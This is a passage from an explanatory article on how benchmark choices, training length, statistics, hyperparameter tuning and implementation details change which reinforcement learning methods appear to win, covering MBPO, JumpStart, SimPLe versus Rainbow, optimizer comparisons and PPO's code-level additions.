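To test this explanation, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled all of the model's prediction targets so that states and rewards varied by similar amounts. The reward prediction error almost disappeared, the critic's estimates rose as the agent explored, and the policy began to improve. They used only three seeds, but changing the first step in the explanation changed each later step as expected, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between bad models and bad scores.

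MBPO still did worse than SAC on this task, which led them to the second problem. Like many model-based methods, MBPO predicts how much the state will change instead of predicting the next state. This is usually sensible, because most quantities change little from one step to the next. MBPO's model also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which was much higher on the humanoid task than on Gym's walker. When the model predicted the next state directly, its uncertainty fell sharply.

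### Repairing MBPO

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then tried all four combinations of the two changes on the seven failing tasks, with three seeds per combination:

| | Model predicts the change in state | Model predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Original scales | Close to random | Close to random |
| Rescaled targets | Modest improvement, low scores | Strong on five of seven tasks |

In the table, predicting the next state did almost nothing on its own, and rescaling did only a little, so a researcher who tested one change at a time could easily have dismissed both. The earlier search over 174 variations failed because it covered the model's numerical settings but neither of these two choices. More tuning of the same settings would probably not have helped.

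In a fuller test with six seeds, MBPO with both changes beat SAC on five of the seven tasks: standing, walking and running with the humanoid, and walking and running with the four-legged robot. It also matched the original MBPO on all six Gym tasks. Two later methods that build on MBPO, M2AC and MACURA, try to protect the policy by filtering out synthetic transitions for which the model's predictions are uncertain. Both had failed on the humanoid standing task but learned it with the repaired model, although Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did not tune either method extensively and tried them only on this task.

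The developers tested their own repair, and they used the humanoid standing task both to find the two changes and to evaluate them. The seven tasks were also the ones on which MBPO had done worst, so the results don't show how the repaired version compares with SAC on the other eight. Beating ordinary SAC on the four-legged tasks doesn't make repaired MBPO the better choice there, because the 2025 experiments had already shown that SAC with periodic resets is much stronger than ordinary SAC on those tasks. The evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that MBPO's collapse was avoidable, since the repaired version learned five tasks on which the original had never got beyond random behavior.

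The repair did not fix MBPO on the two Hopper tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suspected the robot's contact sensor, whose reading jumps abruptly when the foot touches the ground, because MBPO's model assumes smoother behavior. Removing the sensor let repaired MBPO match SAC at standing, but not at hopping. The sensor is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the 2025 experiments MBPO did worse than SAC on the Hopper even when the simulator, which predicts contact perfectly, replaced the model.

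### Do different tasks simply favor different methods?

A skeptic could accept all of these results and still see nothing wrong with testing on Gym alone. The two Hoppers have different joints, sensors and rewards, so they are different tasks, and a method may suit one better than the other. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, which gave the 2025 paper its title, no method can be the best on every possible problem. On this view, MBPO is suited to tasks like Gym's, and its failure on the Control Suite is no cause for alarm.

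The theorem adds little to this argument because it concerns all possible problems, most of which are nothing like controlling a walking robot. It doesn't prevent one method from beating another on two similar suites. Voelcker and colleagues grant that two environments with different bodies and sensors may well behave differently, but they argue that a method suited to the wider class of problems the benchmark represents should at least cope with another robot of the same kind with the same goal.

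On the five repaired tasks, MBPO had failed because of a correctable flaw that testing on Gym had concealed, not because it was specialized for Gym. The repair did not lower its scores on any of the six Gym tasks, which it should have done if the same trait made MBPO strong on Gym and weak on the Control Suite. The better model also lifted MBPO above SAC, which should not have happened if synthetic experience were simply unhelpful on the Control Suite.

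Results from other methods support this reading. TD-MPC2, which Voelcker and colleagues left out, uses a learned model and succeeds on the Control Suite's Hopper without early endings. DreamerV3, which trains its policy on imagined experience as Dyna does, learns efficiently across the Control Suite. The 2025 results from Barkley and Fridovich-Keil therefore apply to only some Dyna-style methods, as they acknowledge. However, these successes don't show that either method would do equally well in Gym. DreamerV3's developers did not test it there, so it could have a hidden weakness.

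The skeptic has a better case on the two Hopper tasks, where nobody has yet shown that a version of MBPO can do well without doing worse on other tasks. A model designed for abrupt contact signals might work less well on other robots. DIAYN is another plausible case of real specialization. Its objective rewards any behavior that is easy to recognize, so holding a pose is a good solution on a suite where the robot can lie still. Someone who wants movement has to change the objective or choose an environment that rules out poses.

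Scores from two suites cannot show whether a method has a fixable flaw or only suits certain tasks. MBPO's results in 2025 fitted both explanations, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, who had examined the failure closely, chose the wrong one for most of the failing tasks. It took a repair to settle the question. Until someone attempts a repair, a method's poor results on another lab's suite are good evidence against the version tested, but much weaker evidence against the idea behind it.

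## Can the choice of tasks or training length change which method wins?

Moving MBPO from Gym to the Control Suite changed the robots, the rewards and the rules for ending an episode all at once. Smaller choices can also change which method comes first. Labs decide which tasks in a suite to run, how long to train, and whether to measure training in steps or in hours.

### Drawing small benchmarks from a large one

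JumpStart, the collection of training runs that Omi and colleagues released in September 2026, allows a direct test of the effect of task choice. It covers offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try out actions. Researchers use offline learning when trial and error would be slow, expensive or unsafe.

The team trained 162,864 policies with ten methods on 114 data sets, which took nearly a million GPU hours. All ten methods ran on the 57 data sets for continuous control. The overall winner was ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which imitates recorded behavior by predicting short sequences of actions.

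Omi and colleagues then checked how often a smaller benchmark would have changed the winner. They drew 2,000 random subsets of the 57 data sets at each of four sizes and ranked the methods on every subset by IQM and by optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of the expert's. The percentages below count only subsets in which a method other than ACT came first on both measures.

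| Data sets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.45% |

At 25 data sets, about 10% of random benchmarks had a different winner from the full collection. Published benchmarks are often at the small end of this range. The paper that introduced Decision Transformer, one of the ten methods, tested continuous control on 12 data sets, with three kinds of data from each of four environments. At that size, almost one in four random benchmarks has a different winner from the full collection, even though the team comparing the ten methods tuned each one extensively on every data set.

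These percentages have two weaknesses. A subset of 20 tasks contains more than a third of the full collection, so some agreement is guaranteed, and a benchmark of entirely new tasks might agree less. The strongest methods also often performed similarly overall, so a change of winner may reflect only a small change in scores.

A lab could shift the ranking further by choosing its data sets deliberately. Among their 8,000 random subsets, Omi and colleagues found a subset of 12 data sets on which ACT came first by a clear margin, one of 10 on which Decision Transformer did, and one of 12 on which BCQ did. Supporters of any of these three methods could therefore have published a benchmark of ordinary size on which their method clearly won.

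A lab could find a subset of tasks that changes the winner after only a few tries. If each random subset of 10 tasks has a 24.7% chance of producing a different winner, the chance that at least one of five subsets does so is 1 − 0.753⁵, or about 76%. The new winner won't always be the method the lab wants to promote, so a real search would take longer, but readers of the published result would never see the discarded subsets.

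Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) had already argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* that a method needs luck with the choice of tasks as well as merit. They re-ranked more than 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, and found that the 70 ways to choose four tasks produced six different winners. They also compared seven offline reinforcement learning methods. The ranking on a single Atari game had an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only about 0.49 with the overall Atari ranking, and the average for Control Suite tasks was about 0.54. These comparisons used scores from earlier studies, so unequal tuning could have contributed to the disagreement, though JumpStart makes that explanation much less likely.

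Dehghani and colleagues also described a slower effect, in which common benchmarks influence which methods researchers develop because reviewers expect results on them. In GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, seven of the eight tasks involve comparing two or more pieces of text. This favors networks that can process the texts together, whether or not they understand language better in general.

### Where the training data came from

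Omi and colleagues also divided the 57 data sets by the source of the recorded behavior. Seven came from people, 32 from agents trained by reinforcement learning, eight from scripted controllers, and four wholly or partly from policies that imitated other behavior. The remaining six combined planners with trained agents.

Rankings from one source were a poor guide to rankings from another. Across the ten pairs of sources, tau averaged 0.164 by the optimality gap and 0.173 by the IQM, and it was negative for some pairs of sources. A tau of 0.17 means that two sources rank about 58% of method pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

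Most of this disagreement probably comes from the small size of the groups. When the team formed random groups of the same sizes, tau rose only to about 0.26, which means 63% of pairs were in the same order. The source of the data seems to account for the rest, but it overlaps with the type of task. BCQ led on scripted data and on the PointMaze navigation tasks, while Decision Transformer led on imitated data and on the Adroit robotic-hand tasks. If the scripted data sets are largely the PointMaze ones and the imitated data sets largely the Adroit ones, the comparison can't separate the effects of source and task.

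Some of the differences may reflect real strengths. For example, VQ-BeT, which is designed to learn from demonstrations that solve a task in several ways, rose to second place on the human data.

### DQN and Rainbow on different games

The choice of games can reverse the ranking of DQN and Rainbow, two of the best-known Atari methods. Rainbow adds several later improvements to DQN. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, compared the two on several selections of Atari games, with five runs per game, and found that which one did better depended on the selection. Labs often run only some of the games to save computing time, and Castro notes that their selections vary widely.

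This comparison shows that a reversal is possible, but not how often an ordinary selection of games would produce one. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained each method 100 times on five games that other researchers had selected because results on them predict results on the whole suite. On a scale from 0 to 100, Rainbow averaged 56 and DQN 22. Even Rainbow's near-worst runs (the 5th percentile) averaged 49, while DQN's near-best runs (the 95th percentile) averaged 28. Rainbow's lead on representative games is therefore large and very unlikely to be luck, although a less representative selection can hide it.

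Castro recommends that researchers report results game by game and rely less on a single average. They should also tune methods on one set of games and compare them on another, as the makers of the Atari suite originally proposed.

### One intersection or 164

A single task can come in many versions, and a benchmark usually includes only one or a few of them. In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested four reinforcement learning methods for controlling traffic lights. They also tested two simpler controllers that don't learn, one of which follows a fixed schedule that the team had tuned. They scored each method by its average delay per vehicle relative to an untuned fixed schedule, so a score below 1 is an improvement.

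On one intersection in Ingolstadt, Germany, the learning method IPPO scored 0.84 (lower is better) and looked like a good choice. The team then trained and tested the methods separately on 164 intersections based on Salt Lake City, giving more weight to common types. IPPO's score rose to 1.7, the worst of the six methods, and both simple controllers beat all four learning methods. Tuning may explain part of the fixed schedule's lead, but it can't explain why IPPO also lost to an untuned schedule. IPPO might have done better with different settings for different intersections.

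### How long the methods train

Training length is also part of a benchmark, and it can change which method wins because some methods learn quickly and then level off while others start slowly and end higher. Castro lists Atari experiments that range from 400,000 frames to 200 million, a factor of 500. The shortest use Atari 100k, named for its 100,000 agent steps of four frames each.

Ezgi Korkmaz tested seven established Atari methods at both ends of this range in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*. Three of them (C51, QR-DQN and IQN) learn a whole distribution of possible future rewards for each action, rather than only the average, as DQN does. Such methods were the strongest at 200 million frames, so Atari 100k researchers usually chose them, or methods built on them, as baselines. The dueling network, a simpler method from 2016, separately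 estimates how good a situation is and how much better each action is than the alternatives.

Korkmaz reports these human-normalized scores after 100,000 steps:

| Method | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling network | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritized replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
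| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

The dueling network beats IQN and QR-DQN on all three measures, and its median is more than four times IQN's. Its lead over C51 is less certain, because C51 has a slightly higher mean. The settings may also suit the dueling network better than its rivals, because Korkmaz took them from the paper on DrQ, a method that trains a dueling network on randomly altered images.

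A theoretical result in the same paper explains how such a reversal can happen. It concerns regret, the total reward that an agent loses by not playing perfectly from the start. In a simplified setting, and leaving out constants, regret after *K* episodes grows like this:

*regret ≈ d × √K + √d × I × K*

Here *d* is the size of the model and *I* measures how badly the model fits the task even after it has learned all it can. A larger model takes longer to train, which raises the first term, but it usually fits better, which lowers the second. Suppose a small model's regret is 10√K + 0.1K and a large model's is 30√K + 0.01K. After 10,000 episodes, the small model would have lost 2,000 points and the large one 3,100. After a million episodes, the small model would have lost 110,000 and the large one 40,000. The theorem shows that such reversals can occur, but it assumes much simpler models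 than the networks that play Atari, so it doesn't prove that model size caused the reversal there.

Choosing baselines by their results in long training can make a new method look much better than it is. The DrQ paper reported an 82% gain over DER, a version of Rainbow adapted to short training. Korkmaz found that the gain over the plain dueling network, on which DrQ is built, was only 11%. Agarwal and colleagues got lower scores when they re-ran DrQ, and the dueling network beat those scores by 15%.

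The list of games in Atari 100k may favor some methods. According to Korkmaz, the team that set up this benchmark picked games on which either its own new method or Rainbow did relatively well.

### Counting steps or hours

Researchers usually measure training length in steps, meaning interactions with the environment. This makes sense for a physical robot, which can take only so many steps in a day. In a simulator, steps may be quick to run, and the limit may instead be the time until training finishes.

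Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, compared three methods by interactions and by clock time on 18 Control Suite tasks, with six runs each. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer interactions than PPO, which learns only from experience its current policy has just collected. However, PPO often reached strong performance in the least time. On the finger-spin task, for example, PPO needed many more interactions to learn than the other two methods but took less time.

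PPO was faster because it trained in 2,048 copies of the environment at once, while SAC and TD-MPC2 used one copy each. These are common configurations, so the result is useful to someone who plans to run the methods that way. It is weaker evidence about the methods themselves, since other researchers have been developing versions of SAC that also train in many environments at once. The graphs also differ in that the one for time highlights each method's best run, while the one for interactions shows the average.

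### How much of this is chance?

Luck can also reverse a ranking. Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that many researchers compared single averages or medians from only a handful of runs, with no range of uncertainty. From its own runs on Atari 100k, the team concluded that a reliable median takes about 50 to 100 runs.

Their reanalysis weakened several published conclusions besides the ranking of OTR above DER. On the longer Atari benchmark, C51's uncertainty range overlapped with that of a version of DQN with a newer optimizer, and Rainbow's overlapped with M-IQN's. Many reported gains on the Control Suite could have been due to chance. On Procgen, a suite of games with randomly generated levels, the method UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of doing better than PLR.

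Agarwal and colleagues recommended adding a confidence interval to the IQM, calculated with a stratified bootstrap. For a lab with five runs per task, the procedure works like this:

1. For each task, a program draws five runs at random from the lab's five, allowing repeats.
2. It calculates the IQM over all the drawn runs.
3. It repeats both steps many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

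They also recommended performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that exceed each possible score, and released software for these methods. The bootstrap has since become standard practice. Tanaka and Mahmood call it one of the most popular measures of uncertainty in the field, and *CIG* (2026), an exploration paper that uses five runs, describes it as the "community accepted way" to report results.

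Labs have changed their statistics more than their number of runs, and bootstrap confidence intervals may be unreliable when runs are few. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) checked how often these intervals contained the true value. It found that they often missed it with few runs, and concluded that researchers need at least 100 runs for each method on each environment. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used ten. Three runs were too few to tell which of its methods was better, and on most tasks the intervals narrowed little after five. But a narrow interval can still miss the true value, so this result doesn't contradict the stricter recommendation.

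Chance probably explains little of the disagreement between JumpStart's subsets. All of the subsets used the same table of scores, so chance could affect their rankings only through errors in that table. When Omi and colleagues ranked the methods again from separate runs, the new IQM ranking over the full collection had a tau of 0.94 with the old one. Errors would matter more in a subset of ten data sets, but two subsets differ mainly in which data sets they contain.

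The usual confidence interval doesn't cover this kind of difference. The bootstrap redraws runs but keeps the same tasks every time, so it estimates how much the result would change with new seeds, not with new tasks. For a plain average over tasks chosen at random from some wider class, the uncertainty has two parts:

*variance of the average = variance between tasks / number of tasks + variance between runs / total number of runs*

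Suppose the gap between two methods has a standard deviation of 20 points between tasks and 10 points between runs of the same task. With ten tasks and five runs of each, the variance of the average gap is 400/10 + 100/50 = 42, which gives a standard error of about 6.5 points. Running each task 100 times instead of five lowers the standard error only to 6.3. Spreading the original 50 runs over 50 tasks, with one run of each, lowers it to 3.2.

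The calculation assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the problems that matter to the user, but benchmark designers rarely choose tasks that way. If a suite leaves out a kind of problem, more runs or more tasks from the same suite won't show how a method handles it.

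## How much of a reported gain comes from tuning?

Confidence intervals also treat each method's hyperparameters as fixed, so they don't reflect that a lab may have tried many more settings for its own method than for the baseline.

### A gain from nothing

Suppose two methods are identical except in name, and the scores of each across possible settings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A lab tries 50 settings for its own method and five for the baseline, then reports the best score for each. On average, it will report about 82.5 for its own method and 71.6 for the baseline, a gain of about 11 points that comes entirely from trying more settings.

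To see where these numbers come from, consider the chance that a random setting scores below 70, which is about 84%. The chance that five independent settings all score below 70 is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. For 50 settings it is about 0.02%. In general, if *F(x)* is the chance that one setting scores below *x*, then:

*chance that the best of k settings scores below x = F(x)ᵏ*

The expected best score is the average of this new distribution. For normally distributed scores, it equals the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation that depends only on *k*:

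| Settings tried | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 71.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 75.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 82.5 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 87.5 |

The calculation assumes that the lab picks settings independently and at random, and that scores have no ceiling. A ceiling would shrink the gap, while a search that learns from earlier trials would reach high scores in fewer trials. The gap would also be smaller if the settings mattered less. With a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 10, it would be about 2 points. The chance of a false win doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Each of the 55 settings is equally likely to score best, and 50 of them belong to the lab's own method, so that method wins with probability 50/55, or 91%.

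It is a mistake to credit the method with the difference between 71.6 and 82.5, which comes from tuning. Running more seeds would not reveal the mistake, because the setting that scores 82.5 really is better than the one that scores 71.6.

### How many trials are enough?

In the JumpStart experiments, scores varied more with the settings than with the seed in 92% of cases. A few disastrous settings contributed to this result, but the share was still 83% after Omi and colleagues removed outliers.

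The team ran up to 200 trials for each combination of method and data set, so it could also check what a smaller search would have found. On continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials. The ranking of the methods took longer to settle, probably because the strongest methods were so close that a small late improvement could still swap two of them. On Atari, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while scores kept rising. The team compared these rankings with the one from the full search, so they had to match by the last trial, and an even longer search might have changed the ranking again.

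Tuning also changed which method won. Omi and colleagues ran the original code for several methods with the settings their authors recommended, or the closest published ones, and compared the results with their own tuned versions on 49 data sets. BCQ was ahead of IQL before tuning and behind it afterward, by both the IQM and the optimality gap. The tuned versions also used different code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. Behavior cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, often came near the bottom of earlier comparisons but finished near the middle on continuous control after the team tuned it.

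### SimPLe and Rainbow

A well-known dispute about Atari was about how one lab had tuned another's method. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) introduced SimPLe in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*. SimPLe learns to predict the next frames of a game and trains its policy inside the predicted game. They allowed it about 100,000 steps per game and compared it mainly with Rainbow, which learns from stored experience without such a model. They reported that SimPLe learned from less data than a "highly tuned" Rainbow on almost all of 26 games. Rainbow needed at least twice as much experience to match SimPLe's score on more than half of the games, and more than ten times as much on Freeway.

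Kaiser and colleagues had spent considerable time tuning Rainbow, but for its performance after a million steps, ten times the length of the comparison. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, tuned it for the short regime instead. These were the main changes:

| | Standard Rainbow | Re-tuned Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Network updates | Every 4 steps | Every step |
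| Steps of reward counted in each learning target | 3 | 20 |
| Steps before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,600 |

Van Hasselt and colleagues also used a smaller network and a higher learning rate. The re-tuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median human-normalized score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% higher by 100,000. It beat SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games, even though they had not tried to tune it exhaustively. This version became known as DER, the baseline in several of the Atari 100k comparisons described earlier.

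The re-test also had a weakness. Two of the three researchers who ran it had helped develop Rainbow, and they compared the re-tuned Rainbow with the scores in the first version of the SimPLe paper, which Kaiser and colleagues later improved. Against the improved scores, it won 13 games and lost 13, as the revised SimPLe paper acknowledges.

Kielak, who had developed neither method, got the same 13–13 split with another version of Rainbow in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020). This version made eight network updates per step, 32 times the usual rate, and beat SimPLe's original Rainbow baseline on all 26 games. SimPLe generates millions of simulated steps and trains on them, and Kielak argued that its apparent advantage came from this extra training on each piece of data. The result fits that explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of extra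 training, because Kielak also changed several other settings. Van Hasselt and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They kept the other settings fixed and found that updating on every step instead of every fourth made their Rainbow much better.

SimPLe was about as data-efficient as a well-tuned Rainbow, an achievement for a method that learns from predicted video. But the evidence no longer supported the claim that learning a model of the game made SimPLe more efficient than existing methods.

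### Do good settings transfer?

Tuning Rainbow at a million steps would have been reasonable if the same settings were also best at 100,000 steps. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of assumption in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, using about 108,000 training runs. They varied 12 hyperparameters of DER and a version of DrQ on 26 Atari games, at 100,000 steps and at 10 million steps (40 million frames).

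Settings that worked well for one of these methods mostly worked well for the other, as expected, since both build on DQN. They mostly did not carry over from short to long training. Even the best value of a small optimizer constant, meant only to prevent division by numbers near zero, differed between the two lengths. Settings transferred worst between games. For batch size, the number of stored transitions used in each update, the ranking of values could reverse completely between Kangaroo and Gopher.

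The study's measure exaggerates the contrast between games and methods. For each hyperparameter value, it takes the difference between the highest and lowest rank across the conditions compared. An extreme rank has many more chances to occur across 26 games than across two methods or two training lengths. The reversals on individual games show that hyperparameter rankings do change from game to game, but they don't show that the contrast with methods is as large as the scores suggest.

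A change in the ranking of settings may also have little effect on performance if their scores are close. Omi and colleagues measured this effect directly for six offline methods. They set each hyperparameter to its median value among the best 10% of trials on other environments, or to the most common value for non-numeric ones. On 25 new environments, a standard software library's defaults gave an IQM of 0.47, these new defaults gave 0.70, and full tuning gave 0.93. About half of the benefit of tuning therefore transferred to new environments, and the rest required a new search.

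### Measuring how much a method depends on tuning

Plotting a method's score against one hyperparameter is a simple way to see how much the method depends on tuning. In their 2023 guide, Patterson and colleagues explain that a flat curve means the method is easy to set up, while a narrow peak means users may struggle to find good values. Such plots become impractical when a method has many hyperparameters, and the number has been growing. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) count 16 for DQN and 25 for Rainbow.

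Adkins and colleagues propose a single number instead:

*sensitivity = average score with the best setting for each environment − average score with the best single setting for all environments*

Here is an invented example with two settings and normalized scores:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Setting Q | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Best setting for each | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

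The sensitivity is 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.20. Researchers who tune separately for each environment would report 0.85, but a user who needs one setting for both would get only 0.65.

Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six variants of it that rescale some of the numbers used in learning. They tried 625 settings on five simulated robots, with 200 runs each. Three variants rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual behavior. All three raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity, and for two of them the sensitivity rose more than the score. Those two variants improve on plain PPO when tuned separately for each robot, but by the formula above they must do worse when all five robots share one setting.

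The measure also depends on the environments and the range of settings. Adding environments where every setting succeeds would make a method look less sensitive. The five robots are similar, so the study can't show how the variants would do on a more diverse suite, where rescaling might be more useful.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, turn the same idea into a procedure for comparing methods:

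1. Run every setting of each method on every environment a few times, for example three.
2. Put the scores from different environments on a common scale.
3. For each method, choose the setting with the best average over all environments.
4. Run only that setting many more times, and report the new scores.

Choosing settings on one set of runs and reporting scores from another removes most of the luck from the reported score. Using a single setting for every problem also reveals weaknesses that separate tuning hides. In a test on six small control problems, a version of DQN looked reliable when each problem had its own settings, but with one setting for all six, it did worse than random play on two of them.

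The team then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing from a large pool of runs. When the simulated researchers tuned separately for each problem with ten runs per setting, they ranked the four methods wrongly 31% of the time on Acrobot and 19% on Cliff World. The new procedure found the correct overall ranking every time with three tuning runs per setting. The two procedures' error rates aren't directly comparable, because ranking methods by an average over six problems is easier than ranking them on each.

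The makers of the Atari suite advise tuning on a few tasks and testing on the rest. When the simulated researchers tuned on two randomly chosen problems out of six, the ranking of the methods varied widely depending on which two they used, even with 100 runs per setting. The advice still guards against tuning to the test tasks, but with only a few tuning tasks, chance in selecting them can decide which method wins.

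### Faster optimizers for language models

Unequal tuning has also inflated claims about language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. An optimizer, usually AdamW, is the rule that adjusts the model's weights after each batch. Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW does.

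In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers. They measured speed by the data needed to reach the same prediction error. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to reach an error that another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.4. They first examined an AdamW recipe that several earlier papers had used as a baseline. Changing only its learning rate made training a small model up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers.

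They then tuned every optimizer by changing one hyperparameter at a time until no single change helped. No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. Soap came closest to its published figure, a 1.4-fold speed-up over AdamW, which Soap's developers had tuned separately.

For the largest models, with 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage fell to about 1.1. It made no clear difference on ten standard tests, where the AdamW model averaged 67.2 and the model trained with Muon, one of the best alternatives, averaged 67.0. This second drop in the advantage reflects model size as well as tuning. It is also less certain than the first, because Wen and colleagues predicted most of the settings for the largest models from smaller ones and checked the predictions against a full search only for AdamW.

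At about the same time, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models to compare a similar set of optimizers in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They also tuned every method, but found that MARS did better than Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with much smaller batches, which make the updates noisier, and MARS is designed to reduce noise. Wen and colleagues also tried higher learning rates for larger models. Both teams tuned carefully and still ranked the optimizers differently, possibly because the optimizers suit different conditions.

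The best optimizer in the tests by Semenov and colleagues was AdEMAMix, which has more hyperparameters than AdamW. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) later reported that its optimizer, ADANA, consistently beats AdEMAMix at scale. But according to the paper, AdEMAMix's hyperparameters were "not swept but set to mirror ADANA schedules." ADANA may well be better, but tuning AdEMAMix separately might have closed the gap.

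### What should equal tuning mean?

Giving every method the same settings can be very unfair. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Using either value for both would put one of them at a disadvantage.

Giving every method the same number of tuning trials makes a comparison fairer, but a method with more hyperparameters has more combinations to search. With five values for each hyperparameter, a method with two hyperparameters has 25 combinations and a method with four has 625. If a lab tries 25 combinations for each method, it covers all of the first method's grid and 4% of the second's. If it covers both grids, the second method gets 25 times as many chances at a high score.

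Counting hyperparameters can overstate this difficulty, because many of them hardly matter. In JumpStart, VQ-BeT had 12 tuned hyperparameters and an average of about 155 trials per data set, while ACT had six and about 190. On a typical data set, three of VQ-BeT's 12 hyperparameters accounted for about three quarters of the measured sensitivity, so its disadvantage was probably smaller than these counts suggest. However, the three most important hyperparameters often differed between data sets, so nobody could have known in advance which to tune. Adkins and colleagues offer a more useful count, the smallest number of hyperparameters that a user must tune for each environment to get 95% of the fully tuned score.

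Trials can also differ greatly in computing time. Kielak reports that one full SimPLe run took more than three weeks, while his version of Rainbow finished within a day. A user could try more than 20 Rainbow settings in the time one SimPLe run takes. If both methods get the same number of trials, the comparison doesn't account for Rainbow's speed, but with the same computing time SimPLe would be left almost untuned.

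Another approach is to tune each method until further changes stop helping, as Wen and colleagues did. This shows roughly what each method can achieve, which is useful to a company about to spend millions on one training run. Someone who wants a method to work on a new robot without searching for settings would learn more from the single-setting procedure. Neither approach accounts for tuning done before the experiment began. An old baseline's default settings may reflect years of other people's adjustments, while the developers of a new method may have tried hundreds of settings that they didn't count.

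Omi and colleagues recommend that papers report the range of settings searched, the search procedure, the number of trials and the rule for choosing the best settings. Labs could also report the best score after 1, 10 and 50 trials, using fresh runs for the reported scores. The exact definition of equal tuning matters little if the new method leads at every budget, but if the leading method depends on the budget, a claim that one is better has to specify the number of trials.

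## How much of a reported gain comes from implementation details?

Tuning covers the settings that a method's developers exposed, but the code also contains many smaller choices, such as how to scale rewards or initialize the network's weights. If the new method's code includes helpful choices that the baseline's code lacks, the method gets credit for the improvement they cause. The best-known example is PPO's lead over TRPO.

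### PPO and TRPO

Both are policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly so that actions that turned out well become more likely. Large adjustments are risky, because the agent gathered its experience with the old policy, and that experience is a poor guide to how a very different policy would do. Both methods therefore try to keep each new policy close to the old one, within a "trust region". They start from the same ratio:

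*r = new policy's probability of an action / old policy's probability of that action*

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), from 2015, maximizes the average of *r* times the action's advantage over the policy's usual behavior. It does this under an explicit limit on the average distance between the two policies, which takes a lot of computation to enforce. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a refinement from 2017, drops the limit and changes the objective instead:

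*PPO's objective = average of the smaller of (r × advantage) and (clipped r × advantage)*

The clipped *r* stays between 0.8 and 1.2 in a typical setup. Suppose the old policy chose an action 10% of the time, and the action's advantage is 2. Raising the probability to 12% makes *r* 1.2 and the objective 2.4. Raising it to 15% makes *r* 1.5, but the objective stays at 2.4, so going past 12% doesn't help. PPO scored higher than TRPO, and researchers widely credited the clipping.

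### Nine changes in PPO's code

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared OpenAI's code for PPO with the published description. The code contained nine additions that the PPO paper left out or barely described:

| Addition | What it does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Limits how far the estimates of future reward can move in one update |
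| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by a running measure of how much they vary |
| Initialization | Sets the first weights by a special scheme, with a different scale for each layer |
| Learning rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate during training, on some tasks |
| Reward clipping | Cuts off extreme rewards |
| Observation normalization | Rescales observations to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 |
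| Observation clipping | Cuts off extreme observations |
| Tanh activations | Uses the hyperbolic tangent function between network layers |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks unusually large updates |

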